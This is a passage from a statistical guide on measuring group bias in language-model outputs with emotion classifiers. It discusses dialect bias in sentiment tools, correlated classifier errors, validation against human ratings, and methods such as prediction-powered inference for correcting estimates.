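| VADER and TextBlob | Human endings | .0779 | .0325 | .045 |
| VADER and TextBlob | GPT-2 continuations | .1909 | .1443 | .047 |

The human-written endings can be used to test the tools themselves. DistilBERT scored the AAVE endings .150 lower than the GAE endings, which were supposed to mean the same. Imperfect translation is unlikely to explain this. Native AAVE speakers judged that 90% of 156 randomly chosen pairs had the same meaning, and people who switch between the dialects put the figure at 95%. If DistilBERT had scored those 90% of pairs equally, the other 10% would need an average gap of 1.5 on a two-point scale to account for the difference. Some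 of the gap may come from the n-word, which the crowd workers were told to translate, while keeping swear words that are not specific to AAVE.

Groenwold and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 produces more negative text when the prompt is in AAVE. Another explanation is that GPT-2 tends to continue in the dialect of the prompt, and the tools score AAVE wording as more negative. DistilBERT's scores fit this second explanation better, because the gap between its AAVE and GAE scores was four times as large on human-written endings with the same meaning in both dialects as on GPT-2's text. The gap on GPT-2's text may also be due to chance. DistilBERT rated 47.8% of the continuations positive after GAE prompts and 46.2% after AAVE prompts, a difference of 1.6 points. If the continuations are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is also about 1.6 points.

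The other two tools give the original conclusion more support. They rated about 20% of the human endings negative in both dialects, but 25.7% of the continuations after GAE prompts and 32.7% after AAVE prompts. The seven-point difference between the continuations is too large to be chance. Still, the tools may make different errors on GPT-2's text than on human text. They rated 55% of the human endings neutral but less than 10% of the continuations, so the two kinds of text clearly differ in more than dialect. For the same reason, subtracting the gap for human endings from the gap for continuations would not isolate GPT-2's bias.

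Ratings of the continuations by AAVE speakers who could not see the prompts would show which of the two explanations is right. Groenwold and colleagues collected human judgements of the continuations, but only on quality, how well they fit the context, and whether they seemed machine-generated. An easier first step is to count AAVE features in the continuations. If there are almost none, the tools can't be reacting to the dialect. If there are many, speakers of both dialects could translate the continuations into GAE and score them again. The gap would point to the tools if it disappeared after translation, and to what GPT-2 wrote if it remained.

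Researchers should make the pairs from the sampled outputs and check which of the classifier's labels change between versions. Suppose that, in 200 pairs, the classifier finds anger only in the AAVE version 30 times and only in the GAE version 10 times. The gap is 20 / 200, or ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 16. Nobody has to label the emotions by hand, so this test can find a serious problem early with little work. But it cannot show which version the classifier labeled correctly, or whether the classifier misreads something other than dialect.

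### Trying a second classifier

The next step is to score the same outputs with another classifier, preferably one trained on different texts by a different team. If the two disagree about which group is angrier, at least one is wrong, and the researcher can have people read the texts that the classifiers score differently.

Agreement between two classifiers is weak evidence that either is accurate, as it is between LLM labellers. Both may have been trained on the same dataset or built from the same pretrained model. Even if their training texts differed, their annotators may have had the same labelling habits. If neither team's annotators recognised friendly insults in AAVE, for example, both classifiers could learn to label them angry. Dev and colleagues point out that a high correlation between two measures of bias does not make either of them meaningful.

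Research on language models shows how strong this overlap can be, although not for emotion labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* models is worth is approximately:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between two models' errors (φ) was .39, so nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, two classifiers would provide about as much as 1.4 independent ones.

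*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, so choosing more accurate models does not solve the problem of shared errors. On one set of questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

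With human labels, a researcher can measure how much two classifiers' errors overlap. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, which concerns diagnostic tests for animals, gives a formula that also works for emotion labels. For calm texts, it is:

dependence = share both label correctly − (share A labels correctly × share B labels correctly)

Suppose classifier A correctly labels 80% of the calm texts and classifier B correctly labels 75%. If their errors were independent, both would be correct on 60% of the texts, and both would mislabel 5% as angry. If both are correct on 70%, ten percentage points more than expected, then both mislabel 15% as angry, three times the expected share. The researcher should calculate this overlap in errors for each group, because it may be greater for one group than for the other.

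Error rates estimated from the classifiers' agreement alone, without human labels, can be wrong if the classifiers' errors are correlated. Medical researchers sometimes use this approach when no perfect test exists, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* tested it in simulations. When two tests had correlated errors and the analysis ignored the correlation, the estimates of accuracy and prevalence were biased, including some of the estimates for tests with independent errors. Standard statistical checks often failed to detect the problem, especially when prevalence was low or the sample was small, and both conditions are common in studies of emotion.

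### Comparing scores with human ratings of generated text

Few studies compare an emotion classifier with human readers on text written by a language model. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, but they did not compare social groups. They changed the emotional tone of a Llama 3 model's output by adding a pattern for one emotion to the model's internal activity, at eight strengths starting from zero. For each of 19 prompts, ten people rated every text from 0 to 7 on how strongly it expressed each of six emotions. The researchers also scored the texts with Emotion English DistilRoBERTa.

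The table shows the correlation between the classifier's scores and the human ratings for each emotion. It also shows how reliable one person's ratings are, and how reliable the average of ten people's ratings is, where 1 is perfect.

| Emotion | Correlation of classifier with people | Reliability, one rater | Reliability, ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | .985 | .43 | .87 |
| Fear | .973 | .36 | .81 |
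| Sadness | .971 | .24 | .71 |
| Joy | .813 | .42 | .85 |
| Anger | .758 | .33 | .79 |
| Surprise | .157 | .05 | .28 |

The high correlations do not show that the classifier agrees with people about individual texts. Diallo and colleagues first averaged all the ratings at each steering strength, so each correlation compares only eight pairs of averages and will be high if both averages rise as the steering gets stronger. The steering also used patterns from the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, and the classifier was trained partly on Reddit comments, so the steered texts may contain the wording it recognises best.

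As the steering towards anger increased, the average human rating of anger rose from 0.9 to 3.1 out of 7. The classifier's anger score rose only from about .05 to .20, while its disgust score rose from .20 to just over .50. Readers also saw some disgust in these texts, so the disgust score is not simply wrong. But the classifier's scores have to add up to 1, so a higher disgust score leaves less for anger. A study that looked only at the anger score would have missed most of the change, which is a risk for research on the "angry black woman" stereotype.

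The unsteered texts are most like the texts a bias study measures. Readers gave them an average of about 2.6 out of 7 for joy, but the classifier's joy scores were low. A classifier can therefore detect large, artificial changes in emotion and still miss the mild cheerfulness of ordinary chatbot text. If a language model were slightly more cheerful towards one group, this classifier might miss the difference.

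The reliability figures also help decide how many raters to use. With three raters instead of ten, the standard formula gives a reliability of about .60 for anger and .49 for sadness. Reliability would probably be lower for ordinary outputs, because the texts in this experiment ranged from unsteered to strongly emotional, which made it easier for raters to agree on their order. Three raters per story may be enough to estimate a group average, but their majority vote is an unreliable standard for any single story.

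In a bias study, researchers should compare the classifier's labels with human labels text by text, using ordinary outputs. They should also calculate the group difference twice on the same sample, once from each set of labels. If the classifier finds six points more anger in stories about Black women and the human raters find one, the five-point gap is a direct estimate of how much the classifier distorts the comparison. This estimate needs its own confidence interval because a few stories can change it considerably.

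### Results that should stop the study

The researcher should decide before collecting labels which results would stop the study.

Researchers should drop an emotion if human readers cannot agree on it. Surprise in the steered texts would fail this test, because its ratings had a reliability of only .28 even when averaged over ten raters. Better instructions or a broader category might help, but another classifier would not, because there would be no reliable labels to judge it against.

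If, in either group, a classifier labels calm texts angry almost as often as it labels angry texts angry, its labels contain hardly any information about anger in that group, and the researcher should abandon it.

Researchers should not publish the reported difference as a finding if the classifier's error gap could be large enough to explain it. An error gap that is not statistically significant could still be that large. Suppose people label 200 bank stories per group as calm, and the classifier's false positive rates on them are 12% for stories about Black women and 10% for those about white women. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −4 to 8 points. At a prevalence of 20%, an eight-point gap would add about 6.5 points to the reported difference, which is more than the six points reported in the bank example. Researchers also should not publish the difference as a finding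 if matched-meaning pairs from the outputs show a gap about as large and in the same direction.

Researchers should not rely on a classifier alone to say which group is angrier if a second classifier disagrees or human labels clearly contradict it. But a classifier with unequal errors can still be useful. In simulations by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, even biased and rather inaccurate classifiers gave useful results when researchers had suitable human labels and corrected for the errors.

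## Correcting group differences for classifier error

Researchers can use human labels to correct a classifier's counts as well as to check them. In the earlier SpanEmo example, 20% of the texts in each dialect expressed anger, but the classifier labeled 36% of the GAE texts and 64% of the AAVE texts as angry. A good correction should bring both figures to about 20% without adding so much random error that the result is useless. With a classifier this poor, some corrections do worse than using the human labels alone.

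### Adjusted counts

The oldest correction takes the equation for the reported share, r = f + (t − f)π, and solves it for the prevalence:

π = (r − f) / (t − f)

With each group's own error rates, the formula gives the correct rates in the example. For GAE, (36 − 25) / (80 − 25) is 20%, and for AAVE, (64 − 60) / (80 − 60) is also 20%. Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it for language models that grade other models.

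Researchers often estimate a single pair of error rates from all their labelled texts, which takes fewer labels. In the example, the pooled false positive rate is 42.5% and the pooled recall is 80%. The formula then gives −17% for GAE and 57% for AAVE, so the false gap grows from 28 points to about 75. Correcting with pooled rates divides any reported gap by *t* − *f*, whether the gap is real or not.

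A negative share is an obvious warning, but a smaller error gap may not produce one. In the version of the bank example where 10% of both sets of stories are angry, false positive rates of 12.2% and 5.6% produce the reported 18% and 12%. Correcting with the average rate of 8.9% gives 15% and 5%. Both figures look plausible, but the correction has widened the false gap from six points to ten.

Fiedler found this problem when comparing Gemma's and Qwen's exam answers. Gemma was ahead in biology, but the judge's labels showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the labels with shared error rates increased that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. With each model's own error rates, the estimate was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

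The interval is so wide because the formula divides by *t* − *f*, which was very small for Gemma's answers. For the AAVE texts in the example, *t* − *f* is 20 points, so the formula multiplies any error in the reported share by five. The corrected share is also very sensitive to errors in the false positive rate, *f*. If the researcher estimates *f* as 55% instead of 60%, the corrected share is (64 − 55) / (80 − 55), or 36% instead of 20%. A random sample of 200 AAVE texts would contain about 160 calm ones, and about one in five such samples would give an estimate of *f* at least five points too high or too low.

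*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With 200 labelled AAVE texts, the corrected share has a standard error of about 17 points, so an estimate of 20% is compatible with anything from 0% to more than 50%.

Fiedler advises researchers to report *t* − *f* for each thing they compare, the difference between these values, and confidence intervals for both. A clear difference means the correction should not use shared error rates, but shared rates can be unsafe even when no clear difference appears. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet correcting with shared rates turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9 points.

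### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a correction that makes no assumptions about how the classifier works. The researcher measures the classifier's average error on a group's labelled texts and uses it to correct the classifier's share for the rest of that group:

estimate = classifier's share of unlabelled texts + (human share − classifier's share of labelled texts)

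Suppose people label 200 AAVE texts and find anger in 45 of them (22.5%), while the classifier labels 130 of the same texts angry (65%), which is 42.5 points too high. If the classifier labels 64% of the remaining texts angry, the corrected estimate is 64 − 42.5, or 21.5%. This method does not divide by *t* − *f*, so it does not magnify small errors.

The method can still make an estimate worse. SpanEmo's label is wrong for 52% of the AAVE texts in the example, so its average error varies a lot from one sample of 200 to another. Chen and colleagues' formula gives the estimate a standard error of about 4.0 points, even with unlimited unlabelled texts. An estimate from the 200 human labels alone has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 points, so the researcher would do better to ignore the classifier.

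Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = human share of labelled texts + λ × (classifier's share of unlabelled texts − classifier's share of labelled texts)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. The best weight depends on how closely the classifier's labels follow the human ones. When there are many more unlabelled texts than labelled ones, it is approximately:

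λ = π(1 − π)(t − f) / [r(1 − r)]

This is 0.38 for GAE and 0.14 for AAVE. For the sample above, the weighted estimate is 22.5 + 0.14 × (64 − 65), or 22.4%, almost the same as the human share.

The next table compares the example's standard errors, in percentage points, when each group has 200 labelled texts and a very large number of unlabelled texts.

| Method | GAE | AAVE | Difference between groups |
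|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Adjusted counts, own error rates | 5.5 | 17 | 18 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Weighted version | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

For AAVE, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 206 human labels, so thousands of SpanEmo labels add as much information as six more human labels. For GAE, the weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 250 human labels. A classifier with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate would raise the GAE figure to 300, and one with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would raise it to about 460.

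Chen and colleagues also tested these methods on human preferences between chatbot answers, using language models as judges and 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% confidence intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for adjusted counts, 35 to 44 for the original method and 27 to 30 for the weighted one. By the standard formula, the human labels alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges did not improve precision in this test.

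One reason is that the weight has to be estimated from the labelled texts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data with *m* labels, the weighted version beats human labels alone only if the correlation between human and classifier labels is above 1 / √(m − 2). The correlation for AAVE in the example is .17, so the researcher would need more than 38 labels for SpanEmo to help. This is only a rough guide for emotion labels, because they are yes or no rather than normally distributed.

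Song and colleagues also explain that the method is valid only if the labelled texts are a random sample of the texts under study and the classifier has not trained on them. If it has, its errors on those texts will be unusually small, and so the correction will be too small. Choosing the prompt or threshold that works best on the labelled texts can cause a milder form of the same problem. A researcher who wants to train on the labels can split the labelled texts into several parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others.

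### Corrections for regressions and uneven samples

A researcher may want to compare groups while holding the topic or length of the stories constant, which requires a regression. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* proposes design-based supervised learning for this purpose. It gives every text a pseudo-label, which the researcher then uses in the regression in place of a human label:

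pseudo-label = g for a text that nobody labelled

pseudo-label = g + (y − g) / s for a text that people labelled

Here *g* is a separate model's estimate of the probability that people would call the text angry. That model is trained on the human-labelled texts and uses the classifier's label and anything else known about the text. The human label *y* is 1 for angry and 0 for calm, and *s* is the probability that the researcher picked this text for human labelling.

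Suppose people label one text in ten and *g* is 0.3 for one text. Its pseudo-label is 0.3 if nobody labels it, 7.3 if people label it angry and −2.7 if they label it calm. Pseudo-labels can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but they are right on average. A text that people would call angry has a 10% chance of getting 7.3 and a 90% chance of getting 0.3, which averages exactly 1. For a calm text, the average is exactly 0. These averages hold however bad the prediction *g* is, although a bad prediction makes the result less precise.

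The probability *s* can differ between texts as long as the researcher sets it and it is never zero. The method therefore suits the sampling plan in which people label every story the classifier flagged and about a quarter of the others.

The researchers tested the method on 18 datasets, one of which concerned emotion. A language model, Flan-UL2, had labelled each of 498 texts with one of six emotions and was right about 70% of the time. The researchers estimated the share of each emotion over many trials, each with 100 human labels.

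| Method | Typical error, in points | 95% intervals that contained the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's labels alone | 2.9 | 67% |
| 100 human labels alone | 3.7 | 94% |
| Design-based supervised learning | 3.2 | 94% |

The correction helped about as much as adding 34 human labels. Estimates from the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, but a third of their confidence intervals missed the true value, and using more texts would not have reduced their bias. The test covered only overall shares, not differences between groups, which a labeller's errors could distort more.

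TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a likelihood-based correction that fits two models at once. The main model describes how anger depends on the group and any other variables. The error model describes how the classifier's label depends on the human label and, if necessary, on the group. For a text without a human label, the method adds the probabilities of the two ways it could have received its classifier label. If 20% of AAVE texts are angry, and SpanEmo labels 80% of the angry ones and 60% of the calm ones as angry, the probability that it labels an AAVE text angry is (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.64. The software searches for the prevalences and error rates that make all the observed labels most probable.

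The error model must include the group, because otherwise the method assumes the same error rates for both groups, much like an adjusted count with pooled rates. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest comparing how well the error model fits with and without variables like group. With few labels, though, this test could easily miss an error gap that matters, so including the group is safer whatever the result.

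In their simulations, this likelihood method was the only one of four corrections that produced estimates close to the true values in every scenario. When the classifier measured the outcome and its errors depended on a predictor, as in a bias study, the method was much more precise than human labels alone only if the dataset was large. Its confidence intervals were also inaccurate when there were few human labels. For a single share, Chen and colleagues prove that a likelihood estimate and the weighted version of prediction-powered inference are equally precise in large samples. The likelihood method is therefore mainly useful for studies that need a regression, but a wrong error model can bias its results.

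### Thresholds and corrections on real text

Yeste and Rosso compared most of these approaches on their 14,569 sentences from news and manifestos, which experts had labelled for human values, not emotions.

The threshold alone had a large effect on the counts. The classifier found 39% fewer mentions of values than the experts did at the default threshold of 0.5, and 28% more at the threshold that gave the best F1, averaged over the values. F1 does not count the sentences a classifier correctly leaves unlabelled, so for a rare category a low threshold tends to give a better F1. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that F1. A classifier whose best F1 is .34 would then count every sentence with a probability above .17, and most of those sentences may not express the value.

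Yeste and Rosso got better totals by setting the threshold for each value so that, in a separate labelled sample, the classifier labelled as many sentences as the experts had. With a sample of only 50 documents, the overall count was typically off by about 4%. But the totals for single languages were off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%. A researcher who adjusts the threshold until the overall share of angry stories is right could still count too many angry stories for one group and too few for the other.

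Next, they compared every pair of languages on each of 19 values, which gave 684 differences. In the expert labels, 126 of these were statistically significant. The table shows each method's average error over all 684 and how many of the 126 it detected.

| Method | Average error, in points | Significant differences detected |
|---|---|---|
| Counts with matched thresholds | 1.29 | 49% |
| Adjusted counts, pooled error rates | 3.02 | 37% |
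| Adjusted counts, each language's own error rates | 3.43 | 10% |
| Slope correction | 1.54 | 50% |
| Expert labels from separate documents alone | 1.34 | 74% |
| Prediction-powered inference in each language | 0.94 | 86% |

Adjusted counts with pooled error rates did even worse on differences between manifestos and news, inflating them by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9, depending on the version. For concern about equality and justice, a true difference of 10.2 points became 30.4. Using separate error rates for manifestos and news removed the inflation on average, but the estimates were so noisy that the method detected none of the nine significant differences. Separate error rates for each language were also too imprecise for the language comparisons, even with 951 to 2,326 labelled sentences per language.

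Slope correction is a simpler way to undo attenuation. The researcher uses labelled data to measure what proportion of known differences the classifier reports, then divides the reported differences by that proportion. If ten-point differences appear as six points on average, the correction divides by 0.6. In this study, it raised the average size of the language differences from 58% to 90% of their true size. It made the significant differences more accurate but enlarged the random error in the others, so the average error over all 684 differences increased.

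The slope must be estimated from the same kind of comparison that it is used to correct. When Yeste and Rosso used the slope for languages to correct the differences between manifestos and news, the corrected differences were about 50% too large. Slope correction also cannot remove a false difference. In the SpanEmo example, the true difference is zero, so dividing the measured 28 points by any slope below 1 increases the error.

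With about 58 labelled documents per language, prediction-powered inference did best, detecting 86% of the significant differences, compared with 74% for the experts' labels alone. With about 22 documents per language, it detected 60%, compared with 51% for plain counts, and with about six it did worse than plain counts. Yeste and Rosso therefore recommend the method for groups with about 20 or more labelled documents each.

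That number is easy to misapply because each sentence in the documents had its own labels. The documents averaged about 28 sentences, so 22 of them provided more than 600 labelled sentences per language. Sentences from the same document tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of independent texts. Even so, 20 bank stories with a single label each would provide far less information than those documents did.

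Labels from a language model, Gemma-2-9B, gave much worse totals. Two prompted versions overcounted value mentions by 61% and 86%, and a fine-tuned version undercounted them by 54%. One prompted version also found novelty and excitement more often in news (4.9% of sentences) than in manifestos (1.7%), while the experts found the opposite (2.1% and 6.9%). Even after each correction, the model's differences were further from the experts' than those from the classifier's uncorrected counts. Gemma-2-9B is small and dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate a current LLM labeller would be.

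### Biased reference labels

Every method described here treats the human labels as correct. Suppose annotators who do not know AAVE see anger in 30% of the AAVE texts, where AAVE speakers would see it in 20%. Both see it in 20% of the GAE texts. With enough labels, every correction that uses separate labels for each group of texts will estimate 30% for AAVE and 20% for GAE, a ten-point difference that comes entirely from the annotators. More labels will only narrow the confidence interval around that difference. A better classifier will not help either, because the corrections count its correct labels as errors wherever they differ from the annotators' labels.

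Yeste and Rosso's data have a similar problem, because a different team labelled each language. The share of sentences labelled with at least one value ranged from 30% in French and English to 86% in Hebrew. Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that their corrections restore the teams' labelling habits along with any real differences between the texts. Some of the success of prediction-powered inference may therefore come from reproducing those habits.

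TeBlunthuis and colleagues also assume that human annotators make no errors. They say their method could in theory allow for such errors, but only with further assumptions about true labels that nobody has observed. Choosing suitable annotators at the start is an easier way to prevent the problem. If a study has labels from both AAVE speakers and other readers, the researcher can run the correction once with each set.

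### Choosing a method by the number of labels

The table below gives the margin of error in percentage points (half the width of the 95% confidence interval) for the difference between two groups. It assumes random samples, a prevalence of about 20%, many thousands of unlabelled texts, and a classifier with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate in both groups.

| Labelled texts per group | Margin, human labels alone | Margin, weighted prediction-powered inference | What to do |
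|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Label some texts. Until then, report the classifier's difference as uncorrected and do not treat it as a finding. |
| 50 | 15.7 | 12.8 | Use the labels to look for large errors. A correction is unreliable with so few. |
| 100 | 11.1 | 9.0 | Use the weighted method in each group, but expect to detect only large differences. |
| 200 | 7.8 | 6.4 | Use the weighted method and report the human labels alone beside it. Drop the classifier if the margins are nearly equal. |
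| 500 | 5.0 | 4.0 | As for 200. If the study needs a regression, use design-based supervised learning or the likelihood method with the group in the error model. |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 2.9 | Drop the classifier if the human labels are precise enough. Otherwise, as for 500. |
| All texts | Depends on the number of texts | – | Drop the classifier. |

The table omits adjusted counts because the weighted method uses the same labels more efficiently. Slope correction is an option only for studies with too few labels per group but many similar groups, and only for describing the average size of their differences.

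A less accurate classifier strengthens the argument for dropping it. With SpanEmo's error rates in the example, labelling 200 texts per group gives a margin of error of 7.4 points with the classifier and 7.8 without it. A researcher could get the same improvement by labelling about 27 more texts per group, without having to explain the correction to readers.

For the bank stories, even 200 labels per group would leave a margin of error larger than the six-point difference. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 18% and 12% requires about 550 human labels per group, more than the 500 stories available, so the researcher would have to generate more. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package, pppower, for planning studies that combine human labels with a classifier's. The plan should also name the main method in advance, because a researcher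 who tries several corrections could otherwise report whichever gives the most striking difference.
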